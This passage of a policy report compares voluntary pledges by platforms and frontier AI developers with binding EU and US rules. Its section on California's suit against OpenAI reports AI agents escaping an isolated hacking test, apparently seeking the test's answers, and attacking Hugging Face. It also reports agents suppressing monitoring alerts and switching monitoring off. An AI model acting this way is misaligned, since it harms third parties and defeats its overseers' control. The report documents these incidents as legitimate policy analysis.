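Taken literally, the companies as a group broke their promise only in the first round. They had promised to review a majority of notices within a day, and in 2022 they still reviewed 64% in that time. But the promise allowed performance to fall from 90% to 64%, and most of the companies let theirs fall. TikTok was the only one to get faster in 2022.

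The code set no target for removals, and the companies' removal rates never converged. Twitter's did not exceed 50% in any round. Part of the gap reflects disagreement about what is illegal. In 2022 Facebook disputed 15.5% of the cases the organisations reported to it, Instagram 16.4% and YouTube 3%. But Facebook left up about 31% of reported posts, so it stated no objection to removing at least about half of the posts it left up.

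### What the tests measured

The companies knew about the tests. They had agreed the method with the Commission, and three rounds in a row took place in November and December. Any of the companies could have added staff for those weeks, though nobody has shown that one did.

A more serious problem is that the companies knew some of the testers. Testers sent about a quarter of the 2022 reports through special channels for "trusted flaggers", and the removal rate for those reports was 25.4 percentage points higher than for reports sent through the ordinary form, up from a gap of 13.5 points in 2021. Given the overall removal rate of 63.6% in 2022, this implies about 83% for the special channels and 58% for the ordinary form.

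Organisations often reported a post as an ordinary user first and tried the special channel only if the company had left it up without replying, which means the special channels did not simply receive easier cases. Some posts came down only when an organisation the company recognised complained about them, so the 58% is the better guide to what ordinary users could expect.

HateAid, one of the German organisations in the 2022 round, later ran the DSA tests in which platforms removed 44–47% of its items after a simple report. This result makes it hard to argue that the DSA raised removal rates far above what platforms had achieved voluntarily. It doesn't prove that rates fell once the law applied, because HateAid's items differed from those in the 2022 round and came from one organisation.

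### How much the threat of a law explains

Almost all the rise in removals came between the first round and the third, at the end of 2017. In December 2016 Věra Jourová, then the EU's justice commissioner, warned the companies that they had only months to show that an approach without legislation could work. Early in 2017 the German youth-protection body jugendschutz.net reported criminal posts as an ordinary user and found that YouTube deleted 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. Germany's justice minister, Heiko Maas, cited these results when he presented the NetzDG bill that March, and the Bundestag passed it in June. When the Commission's third round began, the companies were weeks away from a legal 24-hour deadline in Germany and were building the procedures to meet it.

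The code's most impressive results are therefore weak evidence of what a code can do alone, because they came when legislation was the visible alternative to keeping the promise. The YouTube advertising boycott of March 2017 came in the same period and would have added to the pressure to comply.

Political pressure may also have affected removals in the first round. Platforms removed just over half of the posts reported in Germany but only 11% of those reported in Austria, though neither country had a law like NetzDG at the time. The German government, however, had been pressing Facebook, Google and Twitter since 2015 and had already got them to promise to review most reports within a day. The whole round contained only about 600 reports from nine countries, so the national figures rest on small numbers.

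The same explanation fits the fall after 2019 less well. The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, and negotiators agreed on it in April 2022, so performance was dropping as a law became more likely. The pandemic may explain some of the drop, because companies sent many moderators home in March 2020. Good scores may also have lost their value once a law was certain, because companies could no longer prevent one by behaving well. That second explanation is plausible but very hard to test, because it lets the threat of law account for both a rise and a fall.

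The Commission ran no monitoring round between May 2022 and November 2025, so nobody can say how well Twitter kept the pledge under Musk. He bought the company and cut its staff during that period.

Before testing resumed, the Commission and the national regulators endorsed a revised version of the code under the DSA on 20 January 2025, which added it to the largest signatories' yearly audits. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), the companies that received reports in late 2025 again reviewed most of them within 24 hours. Every company except X classed a significant share of the reports as disputed or mistaken, and many of the mistakes seem to have come from testers using the wrong reporting channel. The Commission warns that the method has changed too much for a comparison with earlier rounds.

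The revised code keeps the 50% target. Average results under the voluntary code had been above that in every round since spring 2017, so the revised code sets a low minimum for auditors to check, and a company could fall far below its best years and still pass.

### The disinformation code

Hate speech codes cover posts that are already crimes. Most disinformation is lawful, so a platform's pledge to act against it has much less legal backing.

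Platforms, advertisers and others agreed a Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 and replaced it with a longer one in 2022. The new code included commitments to cut off advertising income for disinformation, make political advertising more transparent, and support researchers and fact-checkers, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. By January 2025 the code had 40 signatories. Each chose its own commitments, and the companies are responsible for making them work, according to the European Commission's *Signatories of the 2022 Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*.

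Twitter, now X, left the EU's disinformation code in May 2023, about three months before its DSA duties began, but remained a signatory of the hate speech code. One possible reason is that leaving the hate speech code would save it little money, because the DSA obliges X to handle reports of illegal posts regardless.

The other large platforms stayed in the code, but Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* reports that several of them reduced their commitments considerably. In January 2025 the signatories applied to turn the code into a formal DSA code of conduct, and each had to restate which commitments it accepted. Google had told the Commission that building fact-checks into its search results and YouTube was not appropriate for its services, and that it would withdraw from every fact-checking commitment before the code was converted.

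The code's text hardly changed. Its Transparency Centre describes only technical amendments and small edits to the preamble. But from 1 July 2025 the code counted as a benchmark for whether a very large platform complies with the DSA. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* explains that signatories now have to show that they are taking concrete steps. Companies that had been signed up to these commitments for two and a half years dropped some of them when auditors were about to check them.

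The companies may have withdrawn because they were not keeping their pledges and did not want an auditor to find out. Or they may have been keeping them, at least partly, and wanted to stay free to stop. In the first case, the public lost nothing when the pledges became enforceable. In the second, making the pledges enforceable led companies to offer less, and some real safety work may have ended as a result. The published withdrawals do not show which explanation is right.

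When platforms drop commitments they are not keeping, later audits can mislead anyone who uses them to judge the code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform signed 40 commitments, kept 30 and then dropped the other 10. Its compliance rate would rise from 75% to 100% without any change to its service.

Many of the pledges did survive. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* reports that all the major platforms except X joined the converted code. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok have since filed their first reports under it, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation signatories publish their latest reports*. Those reports have the same weakness as the DSA's other paperwork because companies describe their own measures.

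### Meta's change of course in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. No law had required the fact-checking programme, which began in December 2016. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct and set its moderation software to focus on illegal material and the most serious violations.

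The two changes applied in different places, which makes them useful to compare. Meta ended fact-checking only in the United States and kept its fact-checkers in the EU, where the code was about to become a DSA benchmark. But that year it also kept them in many countries with no comparable law, so the DSA can't be the whole reason. American politics explains Meta's choice of country at least as well as the DSA does.

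The looser hate speech rules applied everywhere, including the EU. The DSA did not prevent this, because it does not require platforms to ban hateful posts that are lawful. It does require them to act on reports of illegal posts, but regulators had not yet enforced that duty. HateAid's tests suggest that Facebook's handling of those reports also got worse after the rules changed, despite the duty.

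Meta said it had been deleting too much. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes, and Zuckerberg accused the fact-checkers of political bias. If the estimate was right, some of the drop in moderation was a gain for lawful speech and shouldn't be counted as lost safety. The timing is harder to justify on commercial grounds. Bickert argued that users and advertisers want harmful posts removed, and there is little sign that they had changed their minds that winter. But the government in Washington had changed, which made it less likely that Meta would face American rules if it moderated less.

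At the end of 2026 Meta was still a signatory to the European disinformation code and was still rejecting the Commission's charges in other Digital Services Act cases. An auditor now checks whether Meta keeps its fact-checking promise in Europe. Its eight-year American fact-checking programme had no auditor, and Meta was free to end it with an announcement.

### Scanning for child abuse images

The strongest case for leaving companies alone is their work to detect child abuse online, which the law did not require and at one point discouraged. Many services compare the pictures people send with a database of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of images that analysts have already confirmed as child abuse. A match needs no judgment about context. Some services also use more error-prone software to look for new images or signs that an adult is grooming a child. American law requires companies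 to report the abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house, but does not require them to look for it.

In December 2020, EU privacy rules against monitoring private messages without users' consent began to cover internet messaging services. This left companies without a clear legal basis for voluntarily scanning messages for child sexual abuse images. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and others continued. Reports of abuse images involving EU users fell by 58% in 18 weeks, according to *EU Failure on Child Safety* by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* gives the same figure for the period until the EU created a temporary exemption in 2021.

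Facebook sent more than nine-tenths of all the reports NCMEC received in 2020, so one company's decision probably accounts for most of that fall. The fall is still among the clearest effects of any law in this field, because a rule changed on a known date, a safety measure stopped, and the count dropped. The rule had the opposite effect from NetzDG, since the company cut back its safety work to comply.

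The same thing seemed about to happen again in 2026, when the exemption was due to expire on 3 April. On 11 March the European Parliament backed a shorter and narrower extension by 458 votes to 103, but talks with the governments failed. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) records that members then rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 to 228, and the exemption lapsed.

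This time the companies carried on. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap promised to "continue to take voluntary action" on their messaging services in a joint statement, Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026). Tar (2026), in *Platforms face EU legal 'gray zone'*, reports that lawyers thought the four faced a greater risk of legal challenges by continuing. According to Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, the companies relied on the DSA or their own terms of service instead.

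Sources disagree on whether reports fell, and most of the available evidence is German. The federal police, the BKA, had predicted a drastic decline. Meister published figures from the police and the interior ministry showing that more than 10,000 reports a month still arrived after the exemption lapsed, slightly fewer than before. The BKA said that the numbers often fluctuate and that it could not establish a link to the lapse. Yet its president, Holger Münch, told the press that reports from NCMEC had noticeably decreased, according to osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse*. Both statements could describe the same modest dip, and neither points to a fall close to the 58% seen in 2020.

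Political claims of the loss were much larger. *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, from the centre-right EPP Group in the Parliament, put it at up to 55,000 missed reports a day. That cannot be an accurate measure of what Europe lost, because it would amount to about 20 million reports a year, roughly as many as NCMEC received from the entire world in 2024.

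Critics of scanning point out that only slightly more than half of the reports that reached the BKA concerned anything criminal, so the police receive private images from many people who have broken no law, some of them minors. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), by a network of European digital rights groups, calls scanning everyone's messages mass surveillance, whoever orders it. On this view, Facebook was obeying a law that protects people when it made its 2020 decision, and the fall in reports was partly what that law was meant to achieve.

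The exemption returned that summer. The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, urged the governments to press ahead, which forced a second reading in July. Members voted 314 to 276 to reject the text, but rejection needed 360 votes. They did exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. The governments accepted the change on 23 July, though the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) includes a French objection that the exclusion is very broad. The new exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028 and does not cover encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Negotiators are still arguing over a permanent law and whether it should make any scanning compulsory.

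This voluntary effort held up in 2026, when others gave way, partly because the companies had two advantages that Facebook lacked in 2020. The DSA offered another legal argument, and four of them acted together. Almost nobody defends the material, fingerprint matching costs little once a company has built it, and a firm that knowingly keeps such images commits a crime. Of these last three conditions, only criminal liability applies to hate speech, and only in part. Verifying advertisers reduces revenue, and Meta chose to do it only when a law required it.

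Even here, the company sets the limits of its commitment. Meta began encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023, so its servers can no longer check the pictures people send in them. It had good privacy reasons for the change, and no law prevented it.

German police data cover only one of the 27 EU countries. NCMEC published its 2025 figures in May 2026, so figures for the months of the lapse will probably appear around May 2027. If NCMEC breaks them down by month and country, they should show whether the number of reports fell in the other countries and which companies kept sending them.

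## What frontier AI developers have pledged and what the law now requires

The largest frontier AI developers had already promised most of what American state laws now require. In 2023 and 2024 they told the White House and a summit in Seoul that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, publish how they manage severe risks and guard the models against theft. By the end of 2024, researchers had found public evidence of compliance with only about half of the White House promises. OpenAI apparently did not keep its costliest pledge, to devote a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI. California made the publishing promises binding on 1 January 2026, and the visible change was mainly new documents. When California sued OpenAI that November over AI agents that had broken into another company, the state relied on older, general laws against unfair business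 practices and public nuisances.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behavior, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated images and sound, public reports on each model, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

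In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 363. Vague wording, such as "advancing privacy", caused much of the disagreement.

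The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. Amazon and Meta each met 20, and Apple met 4.

The commitment on labelling AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no images or sound passed automatically. The average among the eight companies that do make them was 84%. The commitment on securing model weights had the lowest average. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits their other figures. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, three met two, and the remaining two can have met only one each, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48.

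A company may have protected its weights well without saying so, because publishing security details can help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to tell the public anything. The scores can also be too generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents it from detecting abuse images.

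The study cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the promises better. If so, the high scorers had mostly pledged to do what they were already doing.

One indicator, whether a company gives its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, comes close to measuring safety investment. Only Google and Inflection met it, although OpenAI scored highest overall.

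### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "Superalignment" team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Few pledges by frontier developers have specified an amount of safety investment.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported the same month that the team never received anything near 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly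 replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, the pledge would have supported less safety work over time than it seemed to. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 units three years later. The promised 20 units would have fallen from 20% of the total to 2%. If the team had used them evenly over four years, it would have had 5 units a year.

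Outsiders could not check any of this, because OpenAI published neither its total computing power nor the team's share. The public learned about the shortfall from people who had worked there.

### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each framework had to describe the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the US think tank CSIS, compares nine laws and pledges, and the Seoul commitments are among the lightest.

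The deadline had some effect. About a dozen of the 20 had published a framework by the Paris summit or soon after, several in the last week or two. The rest had published nothing comparable. xAI published a draft on time but missed its own deadline for the final version, which it finished in August 2025.

Companies have since rewritten their frameworks in both directions:

- In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It also gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.
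- In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. In the same month it narrowed the security standard those safeguards had to meet, so that it no longer covered some kinds of insider.
- In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer while its competitors carried on.

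Google kept its framework but was slow to fulfill a related promise to report on each significant new model. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety report on the model, which had rather little detail, about three weeks later.

No authority could fine a company for any of this, so companies risked criticism at most. OpenAI justified its option to relax its pledges with the same argument about competitors that Anthropic made in 2026.

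### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a way around that problem. Constantin (2026) summarises their two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI labs would agree on how far their systems' abilities may exceed people's, and could loosen the limit as safety methods improve. A lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

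The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put it forward a week earlier as a partial basis for industry limits, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). The model reads a text and gives a probability to each word before seeing it (strictly, to each word fragment). Then:

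perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. At 50% the perplexity is 2, so a lower number means a better model.

The number takes little computation, but it depends on the test text, and labs would have to agree on a text that none of their models had been trained on. Training on tasks with graded results can also make a model much better at practical work without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

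Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They want shared rules because cautious labs would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". The same competitive pressure suggests that a voluntary limit would be fragile, because a lab gains most from breaking it when every other lab is keeping it.

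### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the duties for companies that supply general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. These companies must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies that supply models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

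CSIS judges that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. They cover large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights, which the state laws leave out, and the Commission can designate for coverage a smaller model it considers risky enough.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The quickest DSA fine came 19 months after the Commission formally opened the case, so it is too early to expect a fine under these rules.

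A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. As with the EU's disinformation code, companies can choose not to sign, but here those that don't must still obey the Act and show by some other means that they do.

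### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The AI Act regulates models, and the Digital Services Act now also covers ChatGPT, a product built on them. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, and the maximum fine, 6% of worldwide turnover, is twice that of the AI Act.

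*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains why a chatbot counts as a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", and ChatGPT has been able to do that since it gained web access. OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users of the search function, about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

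But those people are only part of ChatGPT's audience, and the extra duties apply to the search function. They may not cover a conversation in which the chatbot gives a distressed teenager bad advice without using search. The Commission will have to decide whether they do as it supervises the service.

Since 2024, OpenAI has published DSA transparency reports that treat ChatGPT as a search engine, because smaller search engines have reporting duties too. The designation adds audits and a yearly risk assessment.

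### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or have started to. That is ten times the EU threshold. The heavier duties apply to companies that also earn more than $500 million a year, counting their affiliates. Those companies must:

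- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and comply with it;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and any outside testing;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

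A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must not make materially false statements about these risks, though the law excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, and Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, notes that a company violates the law if it breaks its own framework. This penalty is the part of the law that goes furthest beyond the pledges. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 secures only a "disclosure of intent" and does not verify that companies comply. That seems a little harsh, since a company can be penalized for ignoring what it disclosed. But each company writes its own framework and may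 change it at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a careful lawyer would advise against promising anything precise.

Outsiders cannot be sure which models the law covers, because developers rarely publish how many operations they used in training. Brookings, a think tank, estimated that five to eight companies fall under the law but also wrote that no existing model met the threshold. Both can be true only if those companies had already begun larger training runs. Outside estimates put at least one model, xAI's Grok 3, above 10²⁶ operations in early 2025.

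Legislators softened SB 53 before they passed it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, made the assessments of internal models confidential, and narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

New York also weakened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed a yearly independent audit, a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the act's own whistleblower protections. The maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million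 for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

New York's amended Act is stricter than California's in a few ways. Companies must report a critical incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. They must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a fee towards its costs. That office can add reporting rules without another vote by the legislature, which no Californian agency can do under SB 53.

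The two states kept requirements that the companies were already meeting and dropped most of those that would have cost them money. CSIS finds the same pattern across the country. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills includes that requirement. The main exception to the pattern is Illinois, where SB 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved, requires developers to use outside evaluators.

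| Rule | Duties begin | Maximum fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed, not yet in force |
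| DSA duties for ChatGPT | By January 2027 | 6% of worldwide turnover | OpenAI preparing to comply |

California's maximum penalty per violation equals 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that faces the heavier duties. For a company with €100 billion in yearly revenue, the AI Act's maximum is €3 billion, and California could reach a similar sum only by penalising thousands of separate violations.

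### What changed on the Californian date

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) presents much of the framework as a development of what the company had done since 2023. The law therefore required a new document from Anthropic, but probably little new safety work. Anthropic supported the law partly because it meant such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

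That is a fair description of what SB 53 achieves, if one stresses "quietly". Anthropic also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The promise it gave up in February 2026 was in that policy, so SB 53's rule about publishing reasons for a change did not apply to it. (Anthropic gave its reasons anyway.)

OpenAI did something similar. TensorFeed, a news aggregator, dates OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework to May 2026 and notes that the company also keeps a voluntary Preparedness Framework, which it can revise at will. May 2026 is four months after the date set by law, but OpenAI didn't necessarily break the law, because its Preparedness Framework had been public since 2023 and may have been enough to comply. Still, a company with two documents can limit the one it can be fined for violating to the legal minimum and put its more ambitious commitments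 in the voluntary one.

In an early test of the duty to comply with one's own framework, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high", and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI told Fortune that it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. This disagreement over one clause made the breach arguable, and no public penalty followed.

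It is unknown whether companies reported more incidents, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public-records law and the state's first anonymised summary is due from 1 January 2027. Staffing is also hard to track, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires companies to publish how many people work on safety.

Even with those figures, researchers would struggle to isolate the law's effect because SB 53, unlike NetzDG, left no comparison group. It covers nearly every American frontier company and applied to all of them on the same day.

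### Washington and the state laws

The federal government has been trying to remove the state laws since 2025 but has not yet succeeded. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation that year and dropped it. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also created a task force to sue states and threatened some of their federal funding. But an executive order cannot override a state law on its own, so removing these laws would still take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

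The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft in June that would suspend those laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late September, Congress was unlikely to do much about AI before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

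The new Congress that meets in January 2027 seems to want stricter rules. But Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. The state laws remain in force until that deadlock ends.

The administration has been more willing to act on particular models. After Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself, the White House considered requiring reviews before release, but the order it issued in June made them voluntary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had. Also in June, the government issued a binding export-control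 directive that barred people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. The directive did not require any safety work on the models.

A company that expects the federal government to override a state law has less reason to build a costly compliance system for it. That expectation has probably made little difference so far, because the laws cost little to comply with.

### California's suit against OpenAI

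On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the most serious known loss of control by a frontier developer. In July, about 700 of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test of their hacking skills and were apparently looking for the test's answers. They reached five customer datasets.

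In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety, breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. As evidence, he says that OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 to the public. He also alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares. The California Attorney General's Office writes in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Bellack made the same externality argument about platforms.

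OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has found. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports his list of what OpenAI has done since July, including stronger safeguards and published independent reports. Some of these steps came before any publicly known legal pressure. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July and described tighter test environments on 26 August, and Bonta announced an investigation only in September. Publicity or alarm inside the company may have been enough to prompt those first steps.

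SB 53, California's frontier AI law, may not have obliged OpenAI to report the attack, which may explain why Xinhua's account does not list it among the grounds. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. The agents were in a hacking test when they escaped, so OpenAI's lawyers could dispute that the fourth applies.

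A later discovery fits the fourth case better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If OpenAI filed an incident report about this, it is confidential.

The size of any penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and Bonta is suing both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. Courts can also count every misleading communication separately, which cost Johnson & Johnson about $302 million in a case about pelvic implants.

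Bonta also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the alleged violations, and he is asking for court orders that would change how the company operates. Those orders could affect safety investment more than the penalties would. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let each company choose its own safeguards, while a judge could tell OpenAI how to isolate and monitor its tests and hold it in contempt if it did not comply. A federal override of state AI laws might not affect such an order, because the suit rests on laws that apply to every business in California.

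## How binding rules would change frontier AI safety spending

A large AI developer that now spends roughly $1.5 billion a year on safety might spend about $525 million a year more under enforced fines tied to turnover than under pledges alone. Disclosure laws with fines of about $1 million might add $150 million. Both figures are this report's own rough estimates and rely heavily on evidence from platforms. The larger estimate would fall by about half if regulators set fines as far below the legal maximum as the European Commission has under the DSA.

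### What the developers spend now

None of the leading developers is known to publish a yearly safety budget. Anthropic has come closest, estimating that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026, while AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Staff labelled the workloads as best they could, and one week may not be typical. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down together.

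Turning 6% into money takes two more figures. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. How much of that went on research is uncertain, because Anthropic runs its computing power as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes that line from the company's stock-market filing and calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of computing costs in the first half of 2026. Research, model development, internal use and free users shared the rest. If research took 60%:

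$40 billion × 60% × 6% ≈ $1.4 billion a year

The answer is $1.2 billion if research took half and about $1.8 billion if it took 73%.

Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, estimates that Anthropic's training costs were $4.1 billion in 2025. If 6% of that also went to safety computing, the sum was about $250 million, and it grew more than fivefold the next year as the company grew. California's SB 53 took effect during that growth, so anyone who compared safety spending before and after the law would credit it with several hundred million dollars that it had little to do with.

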